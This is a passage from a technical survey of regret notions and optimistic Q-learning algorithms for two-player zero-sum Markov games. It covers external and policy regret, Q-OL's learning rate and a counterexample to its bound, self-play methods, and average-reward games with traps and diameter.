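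A different construction defeats learners that do see the opponent's actions. Liu, Wang and Jin consider an opponent that picks one of its H policies at random in each episode, where each policy depends only on the step and state. As in their construction for history-dependent opponents, the players take turns, and the opponent's action determines the next state and the reward. The learner sees that action, but it would have seen the next state and the reward anyway.

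The learner does not see which of the H policies the opponent drew. To the learner, each episode takes place in one of H unknown decision processes, and it has to find one policy that does well on average over all of them. An earlier result on such hidden mixtures shows that this requires on the order of 4^H episodes. Liu, Wang and Jin deduce that external regret is at least of order min{K, 2^H}/H, in a game whose numbers of states and actions grow only linearly with H.

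The learner can achieve sublinear external regret if the opponent reveals its whole policy after each episode, because the learner no longer has to try a policy to learn about it. Liu, Wang and Jin's algorithm keeps a weight for every policy in a comparison class, optimistically estimates each one's value against νᵏ, and raises the weights of those that did well. The regret from choosing among N policies this way grows with √(log N), compared with about √N for a bandit algorithm that learns only about the policy it plays. There are A^(SH) deterministic policies that depend on step and state, but the logarithm of that number is only SH log A. The resulting external regret is Õ(H²S√(ABK)), even if the opponent's policies depend on the history within the episode.

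Even when the opponent's policies are revealed, low regret is impossible against some comparison classes. Liu, Wang and Jin give a game with one state, two actions per player and H steps, in which the learner scores only by matching the opponent's action at the last step. Before each episode, the opponent chooses all its actions by coin toss, so no learner can expect more than 1/2 per episode. Suppose the comparison class includes policies that depend on the opponent's earlier actions in the episode. With H = 30 and 1,000 episodes, the opponent's first 29 actions are almost certain to form a different sequence every time. A policy written in hindsight can use that sequence to look up the last action, and so wins all 1,000 episodes. Even a learner that plays as well as possible therefore has a regret of about 500.

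If the opponent draws on a small set of policies, a learner can compete even with history-dependent policies of this kind, because the best of them is always a best response to some mixture of that set. Liu, Wang and Jin's second algorithm does not need to know the set in advance. Both algorithms need a lot of computation, which is probably unavoidable. The same paper proves that no efficient algorithm can have external regret polynomial in the size of the game and sublinear in K, unless randomised algorithms can solve all NP problems efficiently. This holds even if the learner knows the rules of the game, the opponent has about H known policies, and after each episode the opponent reveals which one it used.

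| What the learner sees, besides states and its own rewards | Nash-value regret | External regret in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Order √K | At least order min{√(2^H K), K} |
| The opponent's actions | Order √K | At least order min{K, 2^H}/H |
| Its actions, and its policy after each episode | Order √K | Order √K against policies that use only step and state; at least order min{K, 2^H} against history-dependent ones |

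The second row conflicts with a recent claim. *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) states that sublinear external-regret guarantees are well established in the informed setting. It cites Wei and colleagues (2017) and Xie and colleagues (2020), but both works bound a different quantity. Tian and colleagues describe the regret used by Xie's group as the weaker kind, measured against the minimax value, and Liu, Wang and Jin say the same of the regret used by Wei's group.

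Even if "sublinear" is read literally, with H fixed and K going to infinity, seeing the opponent's actions does not make the difference that the remark suggests. A learner could treat each of the A^(SH) deterministic policies as one arm of a bandit, and its regret would eventually grow more slowly than K. This method does not require seeing the opponent's actions, so sublinear external regret is possible in the uninformed setting too. The remark does not affect the paper's own theorem, which concerns empirical Nash-value regret and accounts for the √K in the first row of the table.

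Low external regret is possible in some restricted games. Against a fixed policy that depends only on step and state, external regret of order √K is standard. Tian and colleagues also recall that when the transitions stay the same and an adversary changes only the rewards, external regret is Õ(√(H³S²AK)), even though the learner sees only the rewards it collects. Both lower bounds above rely on an opponent that controls the transitions.

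### Opponents that react

External regret assumes that the opponent would have used the same policies whatever the learner did. Suppose a learner plays Rock in all 1,000 rounds, and the opponent knows the learner's policy before each round and always replies with Paper. The learner earns nothing, and its external regret is 1,000 because Scissors would have beaten Paper every time. But this opponent would have replied to Scissors with Rock, and no fixed mix of moves could have earned more than 500 against it.

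The opposite error is also possible. An opponent might play Rock whenever the learner played Paper in the previous round, and otherwise mix evenly. A learner that always plays Rock then earns 500 on average and has no external regret, since every action does equally well against an even mix. If it had always played Paper, it would have earned 999.5.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, proposed policy regret as the remedy. Let f_k be the rule by which the opponent chooses its policy in episode k from the learner's policies so far. In the notation of Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, who brought the idea to Markov games, policy regret is

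max over π of Σₖ V(π, f_k(π,…,π)) − Σₖ V(μᵏ, f_k(μ¹,…,μᵏ)).

The first sum is what the learner would have earned by using π from the start, with the opponent reacting to π. The benchmark is 500 in the first example and 999.5 in the second. If the comparison class includes a Nash policy, the benchmark is never below K·V*, because a Nash policy earns at least V* per episode however the opponent reacts. And if the opponent always plays the best response to the learner's current policy, as in the first example, the benchmark is exactly K·V*.

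The choice of comparison class matters more for policy regret than for external regret. Nguyen-Tang and Arora state their main bounds for deterministic policies. In rock, paper, scissors, every deterministic policy loses every round against the best-responding opponent, so a learner that plays the three moves with equal probability would have a policy regret of −500 compared with deterministic policies.

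External regret is at least as large as Nash-value regret, so a learner that keeps external regret low secures the minimax value even against an adaptive opponent. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) describes external regret as having no natural interpretation against such an opponent, which is right when external regret is used to measure missed opportunities.

#### Why memory has to be limited

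No learner can guarantee low policy regret against an opponent with unlimited memory. Suppose the opponent has a favourite among the learner's three actions, which the learner doesn't know. If the learner plays it in the first round, the opponent loses on purpose in every later round. Otherwise, the opponent plays the even mix in every later round, and the learner averages half a point less per round. For at least one choice of favourite, the learner has at most a one-in-three chance of opening with it. Expected policy regret is then at least about a third of the number of rounds, and nothing the learner does after the first round can reduce it. Arora, Dekel and Tewari proved the general result for bandits, and Nguyen-Tang and Arora proved it for Markov games.

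The usual remedy is to assume that the opponent's policy depends only on the learner's last m policies, counting the current one. Arora, Dekel and Tewari showed how to convert any bandit algorithm with sublinear external regret into one with sublinear policy regret against such an opponent. The learner repeats each action for a block of τ rounds, where τ > m. After the first m rounds of a block, the opponent remembers only that action, so it reacts as if the learner had always played it.

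After the conversion, the learner makes only T/τ separate decisions in T rounds, and each can gain or lose τ times as much, so the bandit algorithm's regret grows from about √T to about √(τT). The opening rounds of the blocks add another mT/τ. With a fixed m, the best block length is of order T^(1/3), which makes the total regret of order T^(2/3). Nguyen-Tang and Arora note that Dekel and colleagues proved in 2014 that T^(2/3) is the best possible rate for bandits in general.

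The best fixed action can be a poor standard. Suppose the opponent in rock-paper-scissors always plays the move that would have beaten the learner's last one. A learner that repeats one action loses every round after the first, and one that mixes evenly averages half a point per round. But a learner that has noticed the pattern can win every round. After playing Rock, it expects Paper and plays Scissors, then expects Rock and plays Paper, and so on.

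Masoumian and Wright (2024), in *Model Selection for Average Reward RL with Application to Utility Maximization*, use this higher benchmark, the best response over the whole repeated game. They treat the last m rounds of play as the state, which turns an opponent with a fixed rule and a memory of m rounds into a Markov decision process. Their algorithm has regret of order √T even when m is unknown. However, the number of states grows quickly with m. Rock, paper, scissors has nine outcomes per round, so five rounds of memory make 59,049 states. They prove that exponential growth with m is unavoidable.

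#### Policy regret when the game has states

In Markov games, limiting the opponent's memory is not enough. An opponent with no memory is oblivious, so policy regret and external regret are the same, and the exponential lower bounds apply. Nguyen-Tang and Arora therefore also require the opponent to use one fixed rule f throughout. Even then, policy regret can be of order min{K, A^(SH)}. The opponent's reactions to the learner's different policies may be unrelated. For instance, it may play badly against only a single secret policy, so the learner may have to try them all. With five states, four steps and two actions, there are about a million deterministic policies. Having the opponent reveal its policy after each episode does not help in general, because the learner still learns nothing about how the opponent would have reacted to a different policy.

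Their third condition is consistency. If two of the learner's policies agree at a given state and step, the opponent must respond to both in the same way there. The learner then has only HSA responses to learn, one for each state, step and action. For an opponent that reacts only to the current policy, policy regret falls to Õ(H³S²AB + √(H⁵SA²BK)) if the learner sees the opponent's actions. For opponents with longer memories, they also obtain a bound that grows as √K, but it gets worse if some state and action that the learner can reach comes up only rarely.

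Nguyen-Tang and Arora argue that consistency is natural for a self-interested opponent, since playing optimally against a known strategy would require it. This seems doubtful in games of more than one step. If the opponent can steer the learner into one of two rooms, a clever opponent picks the room where the learner plays worse. When the learner improves its play in that room, the opponent switches to the other, although the learner's policy in the state where the opponent chooses has not changed. A best-responding opponent is therefore in general inconsistent by this definition, and the condition fits short-sighted opponents better.

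*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) replaces consistency with a smoothness condition and assumes the learner sees much less, receiving only signals about the state and never the opponent's actions. The opponent again has a fixed rule and limited memory. The smoothness condition requires that a small change in the learner's policy, as it appears to the opponent, cause only a small change in the opponent's response. Different sets of transition rules must also produce noticeably different signals within a few steps.

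Arora's algorithm keeps a set of models of both the game and the opponent's rule that fit the data so far. It picks the most favourable model and plays the best policy for it until the data refute the model or a time limit, which doubles each time, runs out. Because the learner rarely changes policy, the opponent's memory of old policies adds only order mH log K to the regret. The main term is of order √(dK), up to factors such as H, where d measures how many different policies the learner may have to try before it stops making unexpected errors. Arora also proves a lower bound of order √(dK), which holds even if the signals reveal everything and the opponent does not react.

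Unobserved actions therefore do not by themselves prevent learning. But the learner needs a manageable family of models that contains the true one, and d can be very large in a game with little structure. The result covers opponents whose reactions are regular enough to learn, a much smaller group than the arbitrary opponents that Nash-value regret allows for.

### Is the minimax value a reasonable target?

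Tian and colleagues show that the best fixed policy is out of reach, so they adopt the minimax value as a more modest goal. The minimax value is also the most that any learner can earn against an opponent that plays perfectly, so a higher benchmark would only add a shortfall that no learner could avoid. It depends only on the game, so a learner can aim for it without assuming anything about the opponent's memory or how the opponent would have reacted to different play.

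The hindsight benchmarks also have faults. A high benchmark is useful only if the learner could have come closer to it. The learner that could not predict 1,000 final coin tosses had a large external regret that no better method of learning would have reduced. The learner that always played Rock against a best-responding opponent had an external regret of 1,000, twice what any fixed mix could have earned.

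Still, a learner can meet the minimax standard and play badly. Liu, Wang and Jin object that the standard only requires the learner to be invulnerable. In rock, paper, scissors, the even mix has no Nash-value regret and needs no learning, yet it missed out on 250 points against an opponent that only repeated itself. In the lock game, every policy meets the standard.

The problem grows with the number of players. Tian and colleagues extend their method to games with several opponents, whose interests may differ, by treating all of them as one hostile player. They justify this by arguing that the opponents might collude. For a car in traffic, the benchmark would then be the best result the car could guarantee if every other driver were trying to make it fail. That value may be close to zero, and even a careless driver would exceed it on most days.

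How reasonable the minimax value is as a target therefore depends on the opponent. It is the right measure of success when the opponent is strong and hostile. Against a weak or indifferent opponent, it is still a guarantee worth having, but low Nash-value regret is poor evidence that the learner has played well.

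## Optimistic Q-learning when the opponent's actions are visible

A learner that sees its opponent's actions can keep one estimate for every combination of state, own action and opponent's action, as minimax Q-learning does. But to earn close to the minimax value while still learning, it needs a better way to explore than Littman's random moves. In *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?*, Jin, Bubeck and colleagues (2018) recall a single-agent example in which random exploration is very slow. The only reward requires one particular action at each of the first H/2 steps of an H-step episode. If the Q table starts at zero, every entry stays at zero until the learner completes the sequence by luck. With A actions, this takes about A^(H/2) episodes, or about a million when A = 2 and H = 40.

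Jin and colleagues replaced the random moves with an optimism bonus, which also works for matrix games with visible actions. Bai, Jin and Yu (2020) applied the idea to self-play in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play*. Tian and colleagues then adapted it for a learner facing a real opponent and called the result Q-OL.

### The algorithm

Q-OL plays K episodes of H steps. Its table has a separate entry Q_h(s,a,b) for each step h. It works as follows.

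1. Before the first episode, set every entry to H, and every mix of actions μ_h(s) to uniform.
2. At step h in state s, draw an action a from μ_h(s).
3. Observe the opponent's action b, the reward r and the next state s′.
4. Let t be the number of times that play has now reached this entry (h,s,a,b).
5. Update that one entry: Q_h(s,a,b) ← (1 − α_t) Q_h(s,a,b) + α_t [r + V_{h+1}(s′) + β_t].
6. Solve the matrix game Q_h(s,·,·). Store its optimal mix as μ_h(s) and its value as V_h(s).

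The learning rate is α_t = (H+1)/(H+t) and the bonus is β_t = c√(H³ι/t), where c is a constant and ι is a logarithm of the problem size. No reward remains after the last step, so V_{H+1} is zero. The total reward in an episode is at most H, so an entry's starting value is never below its true value. Since α_1 = 1, the first sample replaces the starting value entirely, and from then on the bonus keeps the entry high.

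Consider a state at the last step of a game with H = 10, in which the learner scores 1 for matching the opponent's action and 0 otherwise. Leaving the bonuses aside, the learner's matrix could develop like this:

| What has happened | Learner plays 1 (against 1, against 2) | Learner plays 2 (against 1, against 2) | Chance of playing 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10, 10 | 10, 10 | 1/2 |
| Learner has tried both actions against 1 | 1, 10 | 0, 10 | 1 |
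| Opponent has switched to 2 and beaten action 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 10 | 10/11 |
| Learner has tried action 2 against 2 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1/2 |

In the second row, the learner wins every round as long as the opponent keeps playing 1. The entries for the opponent's action 2 are far too high, but this does no harm because the learner chooses its strategy against the worst column, and these columns are not the worst. The entries may stay at the ceiling forever if the opponent never plays 2.

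The learner is thus optimistic about the rules of the game and pessimistic about its opponent, and it needs to be both. If it were also optimistic about the opponent, it would expect a reward of 10 against action 2, and its own two actions would seem equally good. If it were also pessimistic about the rules, it would have no reason to prefer an action that won every time, as happened with minimax Q-learning with a table of zeros.

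### How much weight old samples keep

The update in step 5 averages all the samples that the entry has received. After t visits, the weight on the ith sample is

w_t(i) = α_i (1 − α_{i+1}) (1 − α_{i+2}) ⋯ (1 − α_t),

because the sample enters with weight α_i and each later update shrinks it. With H = 10 the first three rates are 11/11, 11/12 and 11/13, or 1, 0.917 and 0.846. After three visits the newest sample has a weight of 0.846, the one before it 0.141 and the oldest 0.013.

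This forgetting slows as visits accumulate. After 1,000 visits with H = 10, the latest 100 samples carry about 68% of the weight and the first 500 carry about 0.05%. Old samples should get less weight because they contain old values of V_{h+1}, which the learner computed from less data.

Some forgetting is necessary, but too much would throw away data. Jin and colleagues chose the rate so that an error at one step does not grow much as it travels back to earlier steps. A mistaken value of V_{h+1} enters an entry of Q_h once, but it affects that entry on every later visit. Its total influence is the sum of its weights over all those visits, w_i(i) + w_{i+1}(i) + w_{i+2}(i) + ⋯. Suppose this total should equal the same constant C for every sample. Writing out the sum for two neighbouring samples gives

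1/α_{i+1} = 1/α_i + (C − 1)/C.

With C = 1 + 1/H, the last term is 1/(H+1). The first rate has to be 1 so that the first update replaces the starting value. This gives 1/α_t = 1 + (t−1)/(H+1), or α_t = (H+1)/(H+t). An error can then grow by a factor of at most 1 + 1/H at each step, so over H steps it grows by at most (1 + 1/H)^H, which is 2.59 for H = 10 and never exceeds e, about 2.72.

The plain average, with α_t = 1/t, gives every sample the same weight. The first sample has weight 1 on the first visit, 1/2 on the second and 1/3 on the third, and the total of these weights grows without limit, reaching about 7.5 after 1,000 visits. If errors could grow by a factor of 7.5 at each of ten steps, the bound on the total would be more than 500 million times the original error. A rate of 1/√t instead puts so much weight on the last few samples that their randomness no longer averages out.

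The proofs below use three properties of the weights:

- The weighted average of 1/√i over the samples lies between 1/√t and 2/√t, so the bonuses inside an entry average out to about the current bonus.
- No weight exceeds 2H/t, and neither does the sum of the squared weights, so the average is about as noisy as a plain average of t/(2H) samples.
- The total influence of each sample is 1 + 1/H.

### Why the estimates stay above the truth

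With high probability, every Q_h(s,a,b) in the table is at least the true Q*_h(s,a,b) throughout, and every V_h(s) is at least V*_h(s). The proof works backwards from the end of the episode. After the last step, both the estimate and the true value are zero. Now suppose the claim holds for V_{h+1} in all episodes, and take an entry that has received t ≥ 1 samples. Each sample consists of a reward, an estimated future value and a bonus. Subtracting Q* = r + PV* from their weighted average leaves a weighted average of three terms:

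- V_{h+1}(s′) − V*_{h+1}(s′), the excess of the estimate over the true value at the time of the sample. By assumption it is never negative.
- V*_{h+1}(s′) − PV*_{h+1}(s,a,b), the luck of the draw. This is zero on average.
- The bonus β_i.

Only sampling noise can pull the estimate below Q*. Future values lie between 0 and H, and by the second property the average is as noisy as one of t/(2H) samples, so with high probability noise lowers the estimate by at most c√(H³ι/t) for a suitable constant c. By the first property, the bonuses raise it by at least as much, so the entry is at least Q*. An untried entry is still H, which is also at least Q*. Raising the entries of a matrix cannot lower its value, so V_h(s) ≥ V*_h(s), and the same argument then applies to step h − 1.

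This still holds when the opponent uses the full history to decide when to play b, because once both players have acted, the game draws the next state from the same distribution as always. The proof therefore depends on the learner seeing b.

The sampling error here involves V*, a fixed function that does not depend on the data. Bai and colleagues point to this as a strength of Q-learning, which uses each sample once, with a value computed before the sample arrived. Methods that reuse samples have to account for the dependence between the data and the values computed from it.

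### From optimism to a regret bound

Tian and colleagues state that, with high probability, the Nash-value regret of Q-OL is at most of order

SABH² + √(H⁵SABKι),

where S is the largest number of states at any one step. Most of the argument follows Jin and colleagues' proof for a single agent. For the state that play reaches at step h of episode k, two gaps matter:

- δ_h is the amount by which the estimate V_h exceeds what the learner will really earn from there on average, given both players' policies in that episode.
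- φ_h is the amount by which the estimate exceeds the minimax value V*_h.

Since V₁ is at least V*₁, Nash-value regret is at most the sum of δ₁ over all episodes.

The argument starts as it did for a matrix game: if the learner really earns less than V_h(s), then on average the entries that the players reach must be too high. An entry can be too high because of its bonuses, or because the future values it averages are too high. Working this out gives, apart from noise that averages to zero,

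δ_h ≤ δ_{h+1} + (weighted average of earlier φ_{h+1}) − (current φ_{h+1}) + bonuses.

When we sum this over episodes, each φ_{h+1} has total weight at most 1 + 1/H in the first bracket and weight 1 in the second. This leaves at most 1/H times the sum of φ_{h+1}.

A single agent cannot earn more than the optimal value, so in that case φ is never larger than δ. The sum of δ at one step is then at most 1 + 1/H times the sum at the next step, plus the bonuses, and the compounding costs no more than a factor of e. The size of the bound comes from the bonuses:

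| Factor | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| H | A future value can be as large as H, and so can its random error |
| √H | Forgetting leaves only about t/H useful samples after t visits |
| √(SABK) | At each step, K visits spread over up to SAB entries, and the bonuses add up as they do in a matrix game |
| H | The bonuses add up over the H steps |

Their product is √(H⁵SABK). The separate term SABH² accounts for first visits, since there are SAB entries at each of H steps and the first visit to each entry can add up to H to the regret. For a single agent, where B = 1, Jin and colleagues also reduced the regret by a factor of √H for large K by basing the bonus on the observed variance of the next state's value. The reduced regret is still a factor of √H above the lower bound.

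### An opponent that starts badly

If the opponent plays badly, the learner may earn more than the minimax value, and φ can then be larger than δ. Tian and colleagues notice this and bound the sum of φ separately. Their bound treats the difference between V*_h(s) and Q*_h(s,a,b), at the actions played, as zero-mean noise. That would be correct if both players drew their actions from a Nash equilibrium, but the learner draws from its own current mixed strategy and the opponent can play anything. Against a weak opponent, Q*_h(s,a,b) can therefore lie above V*_h(s) in every episode.

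This gap in the proof cannot be closed, because the stated bound is false for some opponents. A game with three steps gives a counterexample. At the first step, the learner chooses between a safe route, which gives a reward of 1/2, and a risky one. The risky route leads to a second state, where neither player has a choice, and then to a third, where the opponent chooses whether the learner receives 33/64 or 0. The minimax value is 1/2, because an opponent who plays optimally would choose 0.

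Suppose the opponent gives the learner a reward of 33/64 on the risky route for a long time. The learner rightly prefers that route and earns 1/64 more than the minimax value in each episode. Then the opponent stops giving this reward. The estimate at the third step soon drops towards zero, but the entry at the second step still includes the earlier rewards in its average. The entry at the first step lags further behind because it averages outdated values from the second step. The learner returns to the safe route only when the entry at the first step falls below 1/2.

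In a run long enough for the bonuses to be negligible, the weights determine the delay. For every 1,000 episodes in which the opponent paid, the learner takes the risky route about 70 more times without being paid. It loses about 35 points in those 70 episodes, after gaining about 16 in the first 1,000. The regret is therefore about 19 points in 1,070 episodes, or 1.8% of K. If the opponent pays for ten times as long, the delay and the regret are ten times as large. This regret is linear in K, so for large K it exceeds any bound that grows as √K.

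The proof does work against opponents who are consistently strong. If the opponent uses a Nash policy, or knows the learner's policy and always plays a best response, the learner cannot average more than V* from any state, so φ is at most δ and the single-agent argument holds. The proof fails when the opponent plays badly for a while and then improves, whether deliberately or because it is still learning the game.

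Tian and colleagues note the underlying problem in their main algorithm, a form of V-learning for hidden actions, where the estimates can stay above the minimax value forever if the opponent is weak. They make the algorithm forget faster by using the rate (GH+1)/(GH+t) with G ≥ 1. Liu and colleagues, in *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games*, describe the same kind of lag as a basic weakness of that approach.

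Faster forgetting also gives Q-OL sublinear regret against every opponent, though the rate is worse than √K. The leftover weight on φ falls from 1/H to 1/(GH). If the learner caps its values at H, φ is at most H, and the leftover weight adds at most KH/G to the total regret. But the averages now contain fewer useful samples, so the bonuses have to grow by a factor of √G. Choosing G to balance these two effects gives a regret of Õ(H²(SAB)^(1/3)K^(2/3)) once K is at least H³SAB.

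### Recomputing the table

A learner with visible actions can recover √K regret by storing its observations instead of averaging old values. For each (h,s,a,b), it counts how often each next state followed. Before every episode, it works backwards through the steps and sets each entry to the known reward, plus the average of the current V_{h+1} over the recorded next states, plus a bonus. This is Shapley's value iteration with estimated probabilities. In the three-step game, when the estimate at the third step drops, the next computation also lowers the two earlier entries.

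The regret proof becomes shorter because old values of φ no longer appear. The overestimate at one step is at most the overestimate at the next step plus a bonus and some noise, so the total regret is at most the sum of the bonuses and the noise. However, the learner now averages V_{h+1} over the same data that V_{h+1} depends on, so the bonus has to cover every function that V_{h+1} could be. This makes the bonus larger by a factor of about √S. It is then of order H√(S/n), and the regret is Õ(H²S√(ABK)).

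| | Q-OL with the original rate | Q-OL with faster forgetting | Value iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Regret against any opponent** | Can be linear in K | Order K^(2/3) | Order √K |
| **Numbers to store** | Order HSAB | Order HSAB | Order HS²AB |
| **Matrix games to solve per episode** | H | H | Up to HS |

Liu and colleagues note in *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* that Wei's and Xie's groups had already obtained regret of order √K when the opponent's actions are visible. Wei's group studied long-run average reward. Xie's group used value iteration, and Tian and colleagues convert its bound to Õ(√(H⁴S³A³B³K)) for tabular games.

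A learner that controls one player needs only upper estimates, whether it recomputes its table or forgets quickly, because its regret depends only on what it earns against the opponent it actually faces. If an estimate is too high and the learner relies on it, the players keep reaching the entries that made it too high, and the bonuses on those entries shrink. A weakness in the learner's policy adds no regret if the opponent never exploits it, so the learner doesn't need a lower estimate to reveal it.

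### Self-play needs two estimates

Self-play aims to find a pair of policies that no opponent can exploit. The usual measure is the duality gap, the sum of what each player could gain by switching to a best response. The pair is an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium if the gap is at most ε. High reward during training is not evidence of a small gap, because the players may never have found each other's weaknesses.

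The Nash Q-learning algorithm of Bai and colleagues therefore keeps two tables. It starts the upper table at H and adds the bonus at each update, and it starts the lower table at 0 and subtracts the bonus. The first player acts on the upper table and the second, who wants the reward to be low, acts on the lower one, so each player uses estimates that are optimistic from its own point of view. In the three-step game, the second player would try the zero-reward action very early, since its lower estimate starts at 0, and the long period of weak play would not occur.

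With two different tables, the game at each state is no longer zero-sum, and there is no known efficient method for finding a Nash equilibrium of a general two-player matrix game. Bai and colleagues instead use a coarse correlated equilibrium, which a linear program can find. This is a joint distribution over action pairs from which neither player could gain by committing in advance to a fixed action. It requires the two players to draw their actions together, and a learner cannot arrange this with a real opponent, although a designer can.

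The same learning rate that fails in Q-OL works here. The algorithm updates both tables from the same samples, so the difference between the upper and lower values at one step is a weighted average of the differences at the next step in earlier episodes, plus bonuses. The sum of the differences grows by a factor of at most 1 + 1/H per step, with no extra term like φ. After K episodes, the average difference at the start is of order √(H⁵SAB/K), so about H⁵SAB/ε² episodes are enough to find the minimax value to within ε.

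Even when the value is known, the mixes that the players used in any one episode may still be easy to exploit, so Bai and colleagues extract "certified policies" from the record of training. To follow a certified policy, a player picks a past episode k at random and plays the first step with that episode's mix. After seeing both actions, the player looks up the visits to the same entry before episode k, picks one with probability equal to its weight in the average, and continues with the mix from that visit's episode. The player repeats this at every step. The upper estimate was a weighted average over the policies of those episodes, so a player who follows the same random mixture earns what the average implies. The method has to store the mixes from all K episodes.

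Running two learners with low external regret against each other and averaging their policies would be simpler. But Bai and colleagues show that an efficient learner with low external regret against every opponent could also solve learning parity with noise, a problem cryptographers assume is hard.

### How many episodes self-play takes

If the second player has only one action, the game is a single-agent problem, which needs at least order H³SA/ε² episodes. By symmetry, some games need at least order H³SB/ε². Together these give a lower bound of order H³S(A+B)/ε². With a hundred actions per player, A + B is 200 and AB is 10,000.

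| Self-play method | Episodes needed, up to logarithms |
|---|---|
| Value iteration with upper and lower estimates (2020) | H⁴S²AB/ε² |
| Nash Q-learning (2020) | H⁵SAB/ε² |
| V-learning, first version (2020) | H⁶S(A+B)/ε² |
| V-learning, later version | H⁵S(A+B)/ε² |
| Q-learning with a reference value (2023) | H³SAB/ε² |
| Lower bound | H³S(A+B)/ε² |

Nash Q-learning removed a factor of S from the earlier result but kept the product AB, which any method that fills in a table of action pairs probably can't avoid. V-learning, which keeps one value per state, replaced the product with the sum. *Improving Sample Efficiency of Model-Free Algorithms for Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2023) reduced the dependence on H. Its algorithm splits each value into a reference, which the learner fixes once it is fairly accurate, and a small correction. Since the reference no longer changes, the learner can average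 it over all its samples and needs to forget old samples only for the correction. The result is optimal in H, S and ε, matching earlier methods that estimate the transition probabilities, but it still grows with AB.

*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Offline Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2022) obtains both the sum A + B and the best dependence on the horizon, but for a discounted game learned from a fixed set of recorded play. Its algorithm needs about CS(A+B)M³/ε² samples, where M is the effective horizon and C measures how well the recordings cover the relevant situations. Optimism would not help because the algorithm cannot collect more data. It instead subtracts a penalty from uncertain estimates, so that each player avoids actions the recordings barely cover.

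## Discounted and long-run average reward

The regret bounds for optimistic Q-learning assume that the game restarts every H steps, but many games never restart. For example, two radio transmitters that share a band play one continuous game, and an early mistake can affect everything that follows. Total reward can grow without limit in such a game, so it cannot serve as the objective. The learner can instead discount future rewards or aim for a high average reward per step.

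### Two uses of a discount factor

Sometimes the discount factor γ is part of the objective, either because money next year is worth less than money today or because, as in Littman's reading of γ, the game may end after any move. In other cases the designer cares about long-run performance and adds γ for convenience, because discounting keeps every value at or below M = 1/(1−γ) and makes Shapley's iteration a contraction. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) describe both uses in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*.

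A discount factor chosen for convenience can distort the learner's decisions. Suppose the opponent's actions have no effect, and the learner can either receive 0.5 per step forever, or receive nothing for 10 steps and then 1 per step forever. Waiting gives twice the long-run average reward. Under discounting, the immediate option is worth 0.5/(1 − γ) and waiting is worth γ¹⁰/(1 − γ), so the learner waits only if γ¹⁰ exceeds 0.5, which requires γ above about 0.933. At γ = 0.9, the immediate option is worth 5 and waiting only about 3.5. If the wait were 100 steps, γ would have to exceed about 0.993, so no single value suits every game.

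Favoring near-term reward can also be correct. Liu and Su (2021), in *Regret Bounds for Discounted MDPs*, describe an environment with two regions, one with rewards between 0 and 1 per step and the other with rewards between 2 and 3. N states separate the regions, and the learner loses 1 in each. A learner that starts in the low-reward region with only N steps left should stay there, even though the other region has a higher long-run average reward.

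Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that every finite single-agent decision process has a threshold below 1, the Blackwell discount factor, above which any discounted-optimal policy also maximises the long-run average. In the investment example it is 0.933. The threshold exists because a single agent needs to consider only deterministic policies, of which there are finitely many. The discounted value of each policy is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, so the values of two policies either coincide or cross finitely often. Beyond the last crossing, the ranking of the policies never changes. Games with simultaneous moves can require random policies, of which there are infinitely many, so this argument does not apply to them.

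### The value of an endless game

The average reward of a pair of policies is

J(μ,ν) = lim (1/T) E[r₁ + r₂ + ⋯ + r_T] as T → ∞,

where r_t is the learner's reward at step t. The average-reward value J* is the highest average that the learner can guarantee, or at least come arbitrarily close to guaranteeing, against every opponent.

This criterion ignores anything that happens in a finite stretch of play, including the ten unpaid steps in the investment example. To choose actions well, the learner also needs to know which states are better to be in. The bias function h* provides this information. The difference h*(s) − h*(s′) is the extra reward, in total over the whole future, from starting in s instead of s′. When the value is the same from every state, and under a condition that the next part of the argument supplies, J* and h* satisfy

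J* + h*(s) = val(r(s,·,·) + Ph*(s,·,·)).

This equation resembles the discounted one, with h* in place of γV* on the right. Adding the same constant to every entry of h* leaves the equation true, so only the differences between its entries matter. The span sp(h*) is the largest entry of h* minus the smallest, which is the total reward lost by starting in the worst state instead of the best one.

In the earlier game with states X and Y, matching actions in X pay 1 and keep play there, while differing ones send it to Y for one step. Nothing else pays. The equation at Y is J* + h*(Y) = h*(X), so the two biases differ by J*. At X, the even mix is optimal and gives

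J* + h*(X) = ½(1 + h*(X)) + ½h*(Y).

Hence J* = ½ − ½J*, so J* = 1/3. The learner loses a third of a point once by starting in Y, but this does not change the long-run average.

### Traps and the diameter

Average-reward regret is T·J* minus the learner's total reward over T steps. Wei, Hong and Lu (2017), in *Online Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games*, explain why no learner can keep this regret sublinear if the opponent can trap the learner in a bad state.

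Suppose the game starts in a hall that gives no reward and has two doors. One door leads to a room that gives a reward of 1 per step while the learner stays there. The other leads to a cell that gives no reward and that only the opponent can open from inside. A player who knows the game enters the room, so the value from the hall is 1. If we swap the doors, a learner that does not know the game makes its first choice with the same probabilities, because it has seen nothing that distinguishes the two games. In at least one of them, it therefore has a chance of at least one half of entering the cell or never leaving the hall. If the opponent never opens the cell, the learner's expected regret in that game is at least T/2. No exploration strategy avoids this, since the learner discovers the trap only by entering it. In an episodic game, the same mistake would affect only one episode.

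Wei and colleagues exclude traps by assuming a finite diameter D. In their definition, D bounds

max over s, s′ and ν of min over μ of (expected time from s to s′ under μ and ν),

where μ and ν are stationary policies. Whatever stationary policy the opponent uses, the learner must have some policy that reaches s′ within D steps on average. The learner does not have to know that policy. It is not enough that the two players could reach every state together: they could do so in the game with the cell if the opponent cooperated.

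In the game with X and Y, play moves from X to Y when the players' actions differ. The learner can make them differ at least half the time by choosing whichever action the opponent plays less often, so it can reach Y within two steps on average. Returning to X takes one step, so D = 2. But if both players always choose action 1, play stays in X forever. The game therefore violates a stronger assumption that Wei and colleagues also study, under which every pair of stationary policies reaches every state within D steps on average.

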